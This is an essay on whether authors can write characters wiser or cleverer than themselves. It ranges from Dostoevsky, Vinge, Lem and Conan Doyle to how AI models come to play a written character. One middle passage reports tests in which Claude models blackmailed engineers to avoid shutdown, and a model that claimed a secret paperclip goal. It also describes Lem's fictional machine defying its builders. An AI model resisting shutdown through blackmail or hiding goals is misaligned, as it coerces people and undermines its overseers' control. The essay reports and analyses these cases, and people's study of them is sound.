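# Whether authors can write characters wiser or better than themselves

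## What it would mean to write a mind greater than one's own

Novelists, playwrights and religious writers have long portrayed geniuses, sages and saints, and critics have long doubted that anyone can portray a mind greater than their own. A character has only the thoughts its author supplies, so when a sage in a novel answers a hard question, the author has to come up with the answer and may not be able to. The problem is also a practical one now, because companies that build AI systems train them on written accounts of an admirable AI character, and the systems may eventually become more capable than the people who wrote the accounts.

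Fyodor Dostoevsky ran into this difficulty in 1879, while a Russian monthly was serialising *The Brothers Karamazov*. In the fifth book, Ivan Karamazov, an unbeliever, recounts cruelties to small children and concludes that history can have no meaning that would excuse them. Dostoevsky's letters to his editor, in *New Letters of Dostoevsky*, show how he planned the reply. He had taken Ivan's incidents from newspapers and thought the senselessness of children's suffering an "unassailable" theme, but he promised that the June instalment would refute Ivan's conclusion through the last words of a dying monk, Zosima. He sent the reply in August, with a note that he had not expressed even a tenth of what he wanted. When Konstantin Pobedonostsev, a conservative statesman and friend, pointed out that the atheist's propositions still had no answer, Dostoevsky wrote back that this was his whole trouble.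 He feared that the Zosima book would not be "a sufficient reply", because it answered Ivan with "an artistic picture" rather than point by point.

Dostoevsky told his editor that he held the same opinions as Zosima. But he seems to have lacked an argument that would answer Ivan's, and he made up for it by giving Zosima a life story and a voice borrowed from others. In a letter that scholars often cite, as Ziolkowski notes in *Dostoevsky and the kenotic tradition*, he explained that he based Zosima on old Russian monks and prelates. He modelled one chapter on sermons by Tikhon of Zadonsk, an eighteenth-century bishop, and said that he would have expressed the same opinions in a different style if he had been speaking for himself. Whether Zosima is wiser than Dostoevsky depends on what "wiser" means and who is judging.

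### Four ways of exceeding an author

Knowledge is the easiest advantage for an author to give a character, because the author can look things up or ask someone. Dostoevsky asked more than one doctor whether the hallucinations he gives Ivan late in the novel were possible. *Spock vs Holmes* (2021), a physician's essay for the New England Skeptical Society, cites Dietrich, a character in the American sitcom *Barney Miller* who has a relevant fact for every occasion. His writers only had to find each fact before they wrote the line.

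Speed is nearly as easy to write. Mr Spock, the half-alien science officer of *Star Trek*, does long calculations in his head during an emergency. A scriptwriter can spend an afternoon on the same calculation with a calculator, and the audience still sees Spock answer instantly.

Cleverness, meaning skill at solving problems and finding means to ends, is harder to borrow, since no reference book contains a solution that nobody has found. Before Sherlock Holmes could draw a conclusion from a dog that did not bark, Arthur Conan Doyle had to notice that silence can be evidence. *Vinge's Law*, an entry on the web forum LessWrong, observes that anyone who could say exactly where the chess computer Deep Blue would move could play as well as Deep Blue. The claim that no character can be much cleverer than its author rests on a similar idea.

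That leaves wisdom and goodness. Wisdom here means good judgement about what matters and what to do in hard practical cases. Goodness means caring about the right things and acting on that care. Zosima is supposed to have both. They belong together here because neither can be checked against an agreed answer. A chess move can be judged by whether it wins or loses, but readers can still disagree about whether Zosima's counsel is any good, well over a century after it was published.

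Arguments about "greater" minds often conflate different qualities, such as intelligence, knowledge and goodness. In *Writing Characters Who Are Smarter Than We Are*, the novelist Steven Pressfield (2010) argues that writers can create characters who are beyond them emotionally and intellectually. His examples are Thomas Harris, who created the murderer Hannibal Lecter, and Arthur Golden, the American who wrote *Memoirs of a Geisha*. But Golden's achievement was largely to know and imagine a life remote from his own. Lecter may well be cleverer than Harris, whom Pressfield takes to be a very nice man, but he is certainly much worse morally. Neither example shows whether an author can write a character who is morally better than they are.

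The NESS judges Holmes more logical and more sceptical than Doyle, who believed in spiritualism and was fooled by the hoax photographs of the Cottingley fairies. Yet Doyle wrote all of Holmes's maxims about evidence, so he knew the principles. He failed to apply them to beliefs he held dear, whereas Holmes applies them routinely. A character can therefore apply principles more consistently than its author without having more insight. This superiority is modest, but it may matter a good deal for goodness, since plenty of people know what they ought to do and don't do it.

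### Telling and showing

An author can easily claim any quality for a character. Writing "She was the wisest woman in the kingdom" takes no wisdom. Literary scholars call this telling, as opposed to showing, and *Telling vs. Showing*, an entry in a handbook of narratology (the study of how stories work), lists seven meanings they have given the distinction. In the sense relevant here, telling means stating a character's trait outright, and showing means leaving the reader to infer it. "John was angry with his wife" is an example of telling, while a sentence in which John looks at her with clenched fists, gets up and bangs the door is an example of showing. The entry quotes Henry James's complaint that a novelist can easily name a process or a stage, but that "it remains the very deuce to represent" it.

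Anger is fairly easy to show because every author knows what angry people do. To show wisdom, an author has to know what a wise person would say or do, which is what is in doubt. An author can show wisdom through words, such as counsel that a reader can weigh, or through choices, especially those that require sacrifice. Dostoevsky relied on choices. He told his editor that Zosima's book would be a story of the monk's own life, not a sermon. He also reluctantly gave the monk some frivolous moments, because a wholly majestic figure would have damaged the realism.

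An author can also seem to show a sage's wisdom by having other characters fall silent with admiration when the sage speaks, or by having the plot prove the sage right. Either way, the reader has only the author's word that the sage is wise. Holmes catches the culprit because Doyle decided in advance who the culprit was. For that reason, The NESS gives Doyle no credit for the solved cases but a great deal for the reasoning on the page, which a reader can follow and check.

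What a story says about a character can also contradict what it shows. *Star Trek* presents Spock as supremely logical. Julia Galef, author of *The Scout Mindset* (cited by The NESS), checked every prediction and probability estimate Spock makes and found that the more confident he was, the less likely he was to be right. Given that record, Captain Kirk is sensible to ignore Spock's odds. The scriptwriters wanted suspense, and they created it by having a logical officer announce that the odds were hopeless.

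### Convincing and trustworthy

Spock has convinced many viewers that he reasons well, but his forecasts are unreliable. A character is *convincing* when readers or judges accept it as wise or good. It is *trustworthy* when it is in fact wise or good, including where readers or judges cannot check. Galef could tell that Spock was convincing but not trustworthy because the episodes show whether his forecasts came true, whereas most of what a sage says cannot be checked against an outcome.

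A character can also be trustworthy without being convincing. Dostoevsky expected readers to shout that Zosima's precepts were absurd. He told Pobedonostsev that they were absurd in the everyday sense, though he thought them right in an inner sense. If he was correct, Zosima is trustworthy on those points but fails to convince. A very wise character might even convince readers less often than a mediocre one, since its judgements would depart further from what readers already believe.

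A novel can mostly succeed by convincing its readers. Dostoevsky said he wanted to compel people to admit that an ideal Christian was a living possibility, and *The Brothers Karamazov* succeeded if readers finished it believing this. But someone who takes Zosima as a moral exemplar, a person to admire and copy, needs him to be good as well as convincing. Anyone who acts on advice from a character that can reply to them likewise needs the advice to be sound.

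### Script, description and procedure

Dostoevsky wrote every word that Zosima speaks, and this *script* fixes the character completely. So any mistake in Zosima's counsel is one that Dostoevsky made or failed to catch, and Zosima has nothing to say about a situation Dostoevsky did not think of.

An author can instead describe a character's values and leave the words to someone else, as a director might tell an actor what a character cares about and ask for an improvised scene. In the best-known current example, *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out the character that Anthropic wants its AI system, Claude, to have. They keep a few absolute prohibitions but generally prefer good values and judgement to strict rules, because rules fail in cases their writers did not foresee. They want Claude to understand its circumstances well enough to construct any rule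 they might have written, and to find the best action where such rules would fail. They concede that judgement is harder to predict and evaluate than obedience to a rule. They also write that the capabilities of the systems they are creating "may come to rival or exceed our own". Several Claude models are listed as authors, so the document is in part a character's description of itself.

The remaining option is a *procedure*, a method that produces the words or moves without the author knowing in advance what they will be. In an early demonstration, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) showed that a computer can learn, in eight or ten hours of machine play, to play better checkers than the person who wrote its program. Samuel gave the machine the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of features that might matter in a position, without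 specifying how much each one counted or even whether it was good or bad. He didn't need to know the moves, but he had a game in which winning is unmistakable, and the procedure could use the results to correct itself.

A procedure for producing wise words can't use winning as its standard, as Samuel did, so it needs a substitute. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure Anthropic used to write sample conversations in which someone asks for advice about an ethical dilemma. Claude drafts the request and then improves it. It next drafts a reply, rereads the whole exchange beside the relevant part of the constitution, and rewrites the reply to fit the constitution more closely. The constitution is the substitute standard here, so the result can be only as good as the constitution and Claude's reading of it.

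### How a language model comes to play a character

Claude is a language model, a program with a vast number of adjustable numerical settings that takes in text and produces more text. Its training has two main stages. In *pretraining*, the program receives the opening of a document and predicts what comes next. The training process then slightly adjusts the settings to make the actual continuation more probable, and repeats this over an enormous body of books, articles, computer code and forum discussions.

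Predicting text well takes considerable skill. A model needs some grasp of multiplication to continue the working of 347 × 28. To continue a story in which Linda asks David for a job reference, when David secretly wants the same job, it has to keep track of what each believes and wants. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), which gives both examples, therefore compares a pretrained model to an author who must work out the psychology of the characters in a story.

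Developers can turn such a model into a rudimentary helper just by choosing the document it continues. They write a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", insert the user's question, and have the model write the Assistant's next line. One early version began with fourteen sample conversations in which the Assistant was helpful, which made a helpful reply the most likely continuation. *Post-training* then adjusts the settings further, making helpful and accurate replies more likely and harmful or mistaken ones less likely. Developers also use this stage to shape personality. RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training*, a lecture on these methods, quotes Anthropic's statement that Claude 3, released in 2024, was its first model trained for traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness.

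*The Assistant* is the character a language model plays when it answers users. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a summary for general readers, compares it to Hamlet, whose beliefs and motives people can sensibly discuss although he does not exist. How far the comparison holds after heavy post-training is an open question, but it still lets us identify the author, which is harder here than for a novel. The model composes the Assistant's words, while the developers supply the description of values and the training procedure and write almost none of the words.

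The developers' task is harder because pretraining has already taught the model other people's AI characters, including HAL 9000, the murderous computer of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and the Terminator. Marks and colleagues started a reply for one Claude model with a private thought about not revealing "my secret goal of", and the model completed the phrase with making paperclips. A machine with that goal is a stock figure in writing about AI disasters, and the researchers find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's post-training encouraged it. More likely, the model supplied the kind of secret an AI in a story would have. Kutasov and colleagues suspect a similar cause in staged tests where Claude models blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. On their account, the model continued the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story, and behaved worse when the AI in it had a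 name other than Claude.

If old stories can have this effect, new ones might reverse it, so developers have begun to produce *synthetic data*, training text written by a language model. Here it is mostly stories, documents and conversations about how an AI should behave. There is some reason to expect that describing a character will by itself change how a model plays it. Marks and colleagues recount a 2023 experiment in which researchers trained a model on many rewordings of the statement that an AI assistant named Pangolin responds in German. When told to answer as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although the training had included no examples of it doing so. Speaking German is a much simpler trait than good judgement. For the harder case, Kutasov and colleagues had a model write openly fictional stories about an AI that acts in accordance with the constitution, and trained another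 model on them. Nobody can write out every situation in which an AI might go wrong, so they hoped to change how the model predicts AI characters will behave in general, and did not aim the stories at the situations in their tests.

### Where the positions part

Much of the disagreement is about whether goodness is like cleverness. If an author has to see what a good person sees in order to write what that person does, then authors face the same limit in writing saints as in writing clever characters. But if people can often recognise a better course than the one they take, an author may be able to write a character who takes the better course without taking it themselves.

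Imagining a wiser person might also change the author. Someone who asks what a sage would say may reach a judgement they would otherwise have missed, or may only restate their own opinions more solemnly. Psychologists and AI researchers can partly test this by comparing the answers people and models give with and without first imagining a wiser person.

Checking a proof is usually easier than finding one, and many readers who could never have invented Holmes's inferences can follow them. It is much less clear that readers can recognise wise advice they could not have given themselves. Where they cannot, selecting the best of many candidate sages will yield the most convincing one, who may not be the most trustworthy.

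The remaining dispute is whether a written character persists in a system more capable than its authors. Anthropic worries that longer and more intensive post-training, which grew substantially during 2025, could make models less like characters. Even a model that stays in character has to keep acting after its authors stop writing. Zosima's advice ends when he dies in the sixth book, but the Assistant continues to meet cases its authors never considered, and they may be unable to tell whether it handled them well.

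## The view that no author can write a cleverer mind

In 1966 the American magazine *Analog* published "Bookworm, Run!", an early story by the science-fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge. Its hero, according to Wikipedia's *Bookworm, Run!*, is Norman Simmons, a chimpanzee whom surgeons have given human-level intelligence and a wireless link to a computer. Vinge never wrote the obvious sequel, in which a human being is enhanced in the same way, but he once tried something similar and offered it to John Campbell, the magazine's editor. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI theory, reproduces Vinge's account of Campbell's reply, which began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

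Vinge took this as a lesson about extrapolation. Writers like him start from present technology and work out where it leads. An author can write a chimpanzee with a human-level mind because the author has one and knows what it is like. When Vinge went a step further, to a mind above the human level, he found himself "precipitated over an abyss". He wrote that a bright man like Mark Twain could have predicted television but a dog never could, and that writers who imagine minds greater than their own are in the dog's position.

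Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, argued that superhuman minds were close. Novelists could once place such minds millions of years in the future, but now their most careful extrapolations ran into "an opaque wall" within decades. He also explained why speed alone would not create the difficulty. Someone locked in a house by guards who think a million times more slowly would eventually talk their way out, and Vinge called this advantage "weak superhumanity". Strong superhumanity would require a different kind of mind. He doubted that a dog's mind run at very high speed would ever reach a human insight, even after a thousand years of dog life. An author can imitate weak superhumanity by spending an afternoon on calculations that Spock does quickly. Campbell's refusal makes most sense as a remark about the strong kind.

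### The law and the principle

Later writers on AI, chiefly the theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, drew two claims from Vinge's remarks, and people easily run them together. *Vinge's Law* is about fiction and holds that a character cannot be much cleverer than its author. *Vinge's Principle* is about prediction. As Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* puts it, in any domain too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. To get from the principle to the law, one has to add something about how authors work:

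1. To put a character's exact move on the page, whether it is a chess move, a battle plan or an answer to a hard question, the author must have that move.
2. The author can get it only by working out what the character would do.
3. Anyone who can reliably work out what a cleverer agent would do, in one position after another, could do those things too, and so is as clever as the agent in that domain.
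4. Therefore no author can supply the moves of a character who is cleverer than the author in that domain.

The third step seems sound as long as it keeps the word "reliably". A weak player can stumble on one brilliant move without being a master, and an author can probably give a character a few ideas that are better than the author's usual ones. This may be why the law rules out only characters who are *much* cleverer than their authors.

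Time is a more serious complication. A reader who commented on the Arbital entry pointed out that anyone could predict every move of the chess computer Deep Blue by working through its calculations with pencil and paper. The reader conceded that this would take an unfeasible amount of time, and the entry specifies prediction without machine aid. But the objection shows that "as clever" has to mean "as clever in the time available", and authors usually have far more time than their characters. Yudkowsky's suggestions for partly evading the law rely on advantages of this sort.

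The law also doesn't apply where perfect play is already known. Anyone who has mastered noughts and crosses can write a character who plays it perfectly.

The second step looks weakest. A novelist who barely knows the rules of chess can give a heroine the winning moves from a grandmaster's published game. The heroine then plays far better than the novelist, who didn't work out any of the moves. But copying requires a source, and there was none for a mind cleverer than any human until people built machines that could outplay humans.

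### What Deep Blue's builders knew

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997. Its programmers could not predict its moves, or they would have been champions themselves, but Arbital points out that they did know the moves were aimed at winning. As the program improved, they could be more confident that it would win, even though its next move became harder to predict.

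A player can be confident about how a game will end without knowing which moves the opponent will make. Arbital explains this with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue. Suppose an ordinary player facing Deep Blue writes down, before each of its turns, how likely every legal move is. A player with no idea could give each of twenty legal moves a 5% chance. RandomBlue then picks its moves at random, using those probabilities. The player's predictions for each turn are the same for both machines, but the player should expect to lose to Deep Blue and has a decent chance against RandomBlue.

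A surprising move also means something different from RandomBlue than from Deep Blue. When RandomBlue makes a move that the player thought unlikely, the random draw has probably produced a poor one. When Deep Blue makes such a move, the player should worry, because Deep Blue chooses the move with the highest estimated chance of winning, which Arbital writes as *EU*. If the player expected move *x* and Deep Blue played *z*, then Deep Blue estimated that *EU*[*z*] > *EU*[*x*], and *z* is probably better than any move the player had seen. The player assigns the same probabilities to both machines' moves, but also knows that Deep Blue chooses its moves to win and is good at it.

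Yudkowsky gives an everyday version in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). A friend drives a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor doesn't know. The visitor can't predict the turns but can confidently predict the arrival, given that the friend wants the visitor to catch the flight, plans competently and knows the roads. Yudkowsky finds this remarkable. One commenter disagreed, replying that a thermostat set to 20°C poses the same puzzle. Anyone can predict the room's temperature, but nobody can say when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The result is easier to predict than the steps because the thermostat switches the heating on and off to produce that temperature.

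The commenter seems right. We can be confident about a superior agent's results without understanding how it thinks, but we need some evidence. Kasparov had a record of beating other masters, and engineers know how a thermostat works. A novelist who invents a superhuman strategist has no such evidence and decides that the strategist wins.

The argument therefore rules out scripts but leaves descriptions and procedures open. Anyone can describe a general who wants to save the city with the fewest deaths and will choose whatever plan does that best. But unless the novel eventually shows the plan, the reader has only been told that the general is brilliant. A procedure can supply the plan. A novelist today could run a chess program and give its moves to a fictional champion, who would then really be better at chess than the novelist.

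Arbital draws a further consequence for people who build machines and for machines that redesign themselves. They have to approve a successor's design without knowing exactly what it will perceive, think or do, so they can't check in advance that each of its actions is good. They need a general reason to believe that it will choose its actions because they serve the goal.

Deep Blue's builders could test such a belief by counting wins. Elsewhere the test may fail, because people may not recognise a better answer. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* compares this to someone in the eleventh century looking at the blueprint of a modern air conditioner, which depends on rules of nature that person has never heard of. The entry counts human psychology among the domains likely to contain rules we don't know, and most questions people ask a sage involve human psychology. Goodness is a separate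 case, since the four steps concern finding the right move and don't cover caring which move is right.

### Keeping the superior mind out of sight

Vinge drew from Campbell's letter the practical advice that writers should keep supermen offstage, or write about them as children or in disguise. His examples were Wilmar Shiras's *Children of the Atom* for children and Campbell's own story "The Idealists" for disguise. Vinge added an option that Campbell had never mentioned to him, showing the superman in senility. He cited an episode of the American television comedy *Quark* that had done this to very amusing effect.

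All of these spare the author from having to think of moves that are beyond them. A child prodigy hasn't yet had the thoughts that the author couldn't come up with. A superman in disguise has a reason to talk like everyone else, and a senile one can no longer talk any other way. When the mind is offstage, the reader sees only the results of its moves, and a less clever person can foresee those results.

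Results can also suggest intelligence when nobody knows what they are for. Arbital gives the example of people finding a giant alien machine. They could recognise metal pipes that hold their shape and superconducting cables that carry power efficiently, and infer that the builders were very capable without learning the machine's purpose. An author can use this too, but human engineers already understand such pipes and cables, so they are evidence of engineers at least as good as ours. To show something beyond our engineering, the author would have to invent it, or say that the machine did things no one could explain, which again tells readers that the builders are intelligent instead of showing it.

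The methods have a drawback, since the superior mind is usually the reason the story seemed worth writing. Vinge (2013), *Technological Singularity*, includes notes that Vinge added to his essay in 2003. In them he observed that space adventures could by then be sorted by how their authors dealt with the plausibility of superhuman machines. He said science-fiction writers had "a bag of tricks" for denying that such machines were possible or for keeping them at a safe distance from the plot.

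Vinge's own best-known trick was to build the restriction into the physics of his fictional universe. In his "Zones of Thought" novels, which began with *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), the highest intelligence anything can reach, machines included, falls towards the centre of the galaxy. Characters of roughly human ability can have adventures in a far future that also contains godlike minds, because those minds cannot function where the humans are. This gives the story a reason for the absence of such minds, which Campbell had recommended.

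### Golem XIV speaks

The Polish writer Stanisław Lem tried what Campbell had called impossible and let a superior mind talk at length in *Golem XIV*. He published the first part in 1973 and the whole in 1981, and the English version appears in his *Imaginary Magnitude*. The work is presented as a book of lectures by a computer, with a foreword by the fictional Irving Creve of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In the story, the Pentagon has spent decades and $276 billion on machine strategists called Golem, short for "General Operator, Long-range, Ethically Stabilized, Multimodeling." The fourteenth machine announces that it has no interest in American military supremacy, refuses to change its mind when threatened with dismantling, and ends up lecturing on philosophy at MIT.

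A second preface defends the builders with an argument that could have come from a discussion of Deep Blue. The builders knew that a lesser intellect could not assemble a greater one piece by piece, any more than Baron Münchhausen could pull himself out of a swamp by his own hair. So they made an embryo that would develop by its own efforts. Within the story, Golem is the product of a procedure, and the builders lost track of its goals as well as its moves. But in reality Lem scripted Golem's lectures himself.

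The inaugural lecture contains real argument. Golem claims that the genetic code is what persists in evolution, that organisms are only its temporary means of getting copied, and that new species come from copying errors. It then proposes a law, "the construction is less perfect than what constructs", and defends it with examples. Algae turn sunlight directly into living matter, while an eagle eats mice that eat plants, and its body runs on pumps, bellows and levers that a medieval engineer would have understood. Golem says that people who see progress from the alga to the eagle have mistaken complexity for perfection.

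A reader can follow this argument and also dispute it. If the standard of perfection is living directly off a star, every animal fails, and one could fairly ask why that should be the standard. Still, the argument is unfamiliar, and a good one for 1973. *Votum separatum*, a page on Lem's official site, credits him with the theory of the selfish gene a few years before Richard Dawkins's book of that name. That is generous, since biologists had laid much of the groundwork in the 1960s, but Lem was ahead of most of his readers.

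Lem did not make Golem cleverer than himself. In a remark quoted on Lem.pl's *Golem XIV* page, he says that many of Golem's views on the accidental creation of man are his own, expressed "with more emphasis and pathos". He rejects Golem's opinion that human emotions and the principles of the Gospels are redundant, but this disagreement does not make Golem more intelligent than he is.

Lem has Creve describe the higher level. Creve says that most of what Golem utters is unsuitable for publication, much of it because no living person would understand it, and that Golem has learned to hold back, as a trained elephant is careful not to injure the people it plays with. This is Vinge's disguise, and it gives Lem a convenient explanation for why the lectures are no harder than a clever human's. Creve also says that Golem can predict what a visitor will think and say a good while later. Golem once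 declared that all of Dostoevsky could be reduced to "two rings of an algebra of the structures of conflict". Creve doesn't supply the algebra. If Lem had been able to, the passage would have been a serious counterexample to Vinge's Law.

A later lecture, in which Golem describes itself, mixes the two methods. "To become a person, I must degrade myself intellectually", it says, because someone absorbed in a problem forgets himself, so a mind that was far more absorbed would have no self left. It also argues that if evolution can be cruel with nobody behind the cruelty, good will can exist with nobody behind it. Both arguments start from something familiar and extend it. The second seems weaker, because evolution's cruelty is only an absence of concern, whereas good will seems to need concern from someone. When Golem speaks of an "upward abyss" of intelligences above its own, the reader can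 only take Lem's word for it.

Lem keeps the greatest mind in the book silent. Honest Annie, a machine more powerful than Golem, stops answering its builders after nine months of education and never lectures. According to a reader's review at Cannonball Read (2021), both machines have left their physical existence in the afterword, and an MIT scientist can only guess what became of them.

Speed was the one superiority Lem could give Golem without inventing better thoughts. According to the instructions for new visitors, Golem composes an hour-long lecture in a few seconds and plays it back slowly enough for people to follow.

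## The view that authors can write cleverer characters by taking longer

Lem presumably spent months on lectures that Golem composes in seconds. The American science-fiction writer Larry Niven has said that a puzzle that takes an author months to compose or solve can take a character seconds. Niven still finds superhumanly intelligent characters very hard to write, but his remark suggests a reply to Vinge's Law. Spock's arithmetic shows only speed, because anyone could do it eventually. But someone who immediately solves a problem that most people would not solve in a week is clever by any ordinary standard, and an author with enough time can write that character.

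Yudkowsky wrote a guide to creating characters cleverer than their author in a series of Tumblr posts, finished around the end of 2014. It describes three techniques. An author can plant things in early chapters that will help with a later problem, while the character has to solve it on the fly. An author can choose only puzzles the character can solve, while the character seems to handle whatever turns up. And an author can decree that a promising idea works, although many such ideas fail in real life. Yudkowsky thinks these techniques allow a limited violation of the law. The character can show more intelligence than the author put in as labour, but "you cannot get something for nothing", and he blames Hollywood's stock geniuses on writers who want to do no thinking at all.

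Many novelists use such methods without a guide. *Yudkowsky's Abridged Guide to Intelligent Characters* (katydee, 2014) recommended the posts to LessWrong's readers. In response, a commenter reported that Wildbow, who writes long web serials, had looked at them and replied, "I dunno, I just do what feels natural."

### Days of thought for seconds of story

In *Characters Who Are Smarter Than You Are*, an episode of the writing podcast Writing Excuses, the novelist Dan Wells gives an example from his book *Bluescreen*. Two gangs are shooting at each other with the heroine caught between them. She is a gamer and hacker who can't fight, and Wells wanted her to stop the shooting by thinking. After a couple of days, he remembered he had already established that everyone in this future has a computer in their head and sees adverts pop up in their field of vision. So in the book she blinds the gangs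 with adverts, which takes her only seconds.

As with Spock's sums, readers see only the time that passes in the story. But the author can also do things the heroine has no time for, such as abandon several attempts, sleep on the problem and look back through earlier chapters. The podcast sets an exercise in which writers note the first solution they think of, spend a week researching and collecting others, then compare them all.

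Wells was lucky that the adverts were already there. If they hadn't been, he could have gone back and added them to an early chapter, which is Yudkowsky's first artifice. A person in a real gunfight can't go back a week and put a useful object in the room. The trick is fair as long as readers see the object before it is needed, because they then have the same materials as the heroine and still haven't seen how to use them.

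Mary Robinette Kowal, another novelist on the podcast, gives her characters her own indecision. Early in a book, she works through a problem on the page in the character's voice, trying different exits from a locked room, and tidies it up afterwards. Later in the book, she works out the problem off the page and lets the character jump to the answer. Sometimes she removes steps so that the character gets there a moment before the reader. Readers have followed the early reasoning and found it good, so they assume that similar reasoning lies behind the jumps. Kowal has usually done that reasoning, but readers would assume the same of an author who hadn't.

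### The ending first

Arthur Conan Doyle learned as a small boy why an author might want to start from the solution. According to *Sherlock Holmes and His Creator*, he wrote a book about a man and a tiger, but the tiger ate the man and Doyle didn't know how to continue. He concluded that it is much easier to get people into scrapes than to get them out.

As an adult, Doyle worked the other way round. *A Day with Dr. Conan Doyle*, Harry How's 1892 interview for the *Strand Magazine*, reports that Doyle always thought of the end of a story first and wrote up to it, taking about a week over each one. Doyle gave more detail in a 1923 essay, which Black Gate's *The Public Life of Sherlock Holmes* quotes. He began with the key idea, hid it, and then stressed everything that could suggest a different explanation. Holmes would see what was wrong with the alternatives and reach the answer by steps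 he could justify.

In *A Study in Scarlet*, Holmes calls reasoning from causes to their results "synthetic" and reasoning from results back to causes "analytic", and claims there are "fifty who can reason synthetically for one who can reason analytically". Doyle could write a character who reasons analytically by reasoning synthetically himself, which is much easier. In "The Red-Headed League", a shop assistant is digging a tunnel to a nearby bank. Anyone who starts from the tunnel can quickly work out that digging it would dirty his knees, but Holmes has to start from the dirty knees, which have many possible explanations. Joseph Bell, the Edinburgh surgeon on whom Doyle modelled Holmes, reasoned in the same direction as Holmes when he recognised a cobbler from trousers worn at the inside of the knee, where the man rested his lapstone.

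An author can make the puzzle harder in stages. The author starts with a simple crime, then goes through the tools, the witnesses, the method and the motive one at a time, replacing whatever is too obvious. Each replacement is a small problem that someone of ordinary ability can solve, but the detective faces the finished crime all at once.

Doyle chose the crimes, so Holmes never faced one that Doyle couldn't explain. This is Yudkowsky's second artifice. Doyle still complained that every short story needed as original a plot as a longish book, and he eventually grew tired of inventing plots.

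Authors who also invent the laws of nature can choose their problems even more freely. Nathan Scalia recommends this in LitReactor's *It's Made Of SCIENCE* (2013), pointing to Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. Its scientists talk expertly about "Bokanovsky's Process", a cloning technique Huxley made up, and no reader in 1932 could contradict them. But the same freedom makes cleverness harder to show. In an afterword reproduced in Kirtley's *Larry Niven on Science Fiction Mysteries* (2009), Niven asks how readers can anticipate the author when all the rules are strange and the murderer may have used time travel or a new device. He thinks a fair puzzle is still possible, "with great difficulty". The author has to tell readers the rules early and keep to them, which gives up much of the freedom.

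Critics disagree about how fair Doyle was to readers. Wells thinks he mostly gave them all the clues, and that this is one reason Holmes became so famous. A critic at Mantex objects that solutions sometimes depend on a hidden trapdoor or on a character who first appears in the last pages. The two critics may have different stories in mind. In stories where Doyle held back the decisive fact, Holmes is only better informed than the reader.

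### Other people's knowledge

Kowal has dyscalculia, a condition that makes arithmetic very difficult, but the heroine of her novel *The Calculating Stars* is a mathematician who does calculations in her head. For most of the book, the other characters treat the heroine as brilliant and Kowal prints only her conclusions. In one scene, however, the heroine explains a formula to a committee of Congress. Kowal took the formula from a technical work on travel to Mars by the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun and used roughly the first sixteenth of it. Elsewhere she leaves blanks in her manuscripts for astronauts and other experts to fill, so on those points the character has real knowledge that her author lacks.

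Research also catches errors, which readers tend to notice more than correct details. Scalia's example is the film *G.I. Joe: The Rise of Cobra*, whose climax depends on ice sinking in water. Doyle made subtler mistakes. He admitted that his "ignorance cries aloud to Heaven" in "Silver Blaze", the racehorse story in which Holmes notices that a dog did not bark. In "The Priory School", Holmes works out which way a bicycle was going from places where the hind wheel's track crosses the front wheel's. Readers wrote in to point out that the tracks cross this way whichever direction the bicycle is heading. According to the extracts in John o' London's Weekly's *How Our Novelists Write Their Books* (1924), Doyle thought that accuracy of detail mattered little in a short story as long as the dramatic effect worked.

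Collaborators can supply ideas as well as facts. Amal El-Mohtar and Max Gladstone wrote a novella about two time-travelling spies who keep outwitting each other, and each author wrote one of the spies. This should help, since each spy faces an opponent written by someone else. But El-Mohtar says that she knew much less spy fiction than Gladstone and dealt with this by having her spy strike confident poses. An author can write a pose without having a clever idea, so this part of her method tells readers that the spy is clever rather than showing it.

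More contributors also bring more bad ideas. Strangers sent Doyle papers about a poisoning in New Zealand and a disputed will in Bristol, but he rarely found such suggestions practical. He thought the same even of suggestions from Bell, whose methods he was borrowing.

### What sixty hours buys

A calculation with invented numbers shows the effect of time separately from the effect of checking. Suppose an author has a 5% chance of finding a sound solution to a problem in any given hour. The chance of finding none in 60 hours is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%, so the author has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. (In general, with a chance *p* per hour, the chance of success within *n* hours is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.) A character who solves every such problem within an hour is doing something the author would manage only one time in twenty.

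Suppose also that 20% of hours produce an idea that looks good and is wrong. Over 60 hours the author can expect 3 sound ideas and 12 wrong ones. What happens next depends on how many of the wrong ones the author recognises, assuming that the author accepts every sound idea:

| Wrong ideas rejected | Sound ideas accepted | Wrong ideas accepted | Share of accepted ideas that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
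| None | 3 | 12 | 20% |
| Half | 3 | 6 | 33% |
| 90% | 3 | 1.2 | 71% |
| 99% | 3 | 0.12 | 96% |

Extra hours don't change the share of accepted ideas that are sound, shown in the last column. After 600 hours, an author who rejects 90% of the wrong ideas has accepted about 30 sound ones and 12 wrong ones, so the share is still 71%. More time lets the author find more ideas, but the author's ability to check them limits how much the extra time helps.

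An author who checks ideas poorly also finishes sooner. If authors stop at the first idea they accept, an author who rejects 90% of the wrong ideas will wait about 14 hours on average, and one who rejects half will wait about 7. The careless author therefore finds the work easier and gets no warning that anything is wrong.

Expert readers can improve the figures in the last column. If four readers each catch half of the wrong ideas, and they miss different ones at random, only one wrong idea in sixteen gets past all of them and 80% of the surviving ideas are sound. Four readers with the same gap in their knowledge would catch no more than one of them would alone. Nobody caught Doyle's bicycle mistake until the story reached people who thought about bicycles, though a short ride through mud would have settled the question. Whether anything could settle a moral question in the same way is much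 less clear.

This view seems strongest where an author can check ideas easily and reliably, as with many of Sherlock Holmes's inferences. Scientific American's *Lessons from Sherlock Holmes* notes that Watson sees the logical link only once Holmes has explained it. An author no cleverer than Watson could therefore still recognise a good inference after enough tries.

### Two stories about raised intelligence

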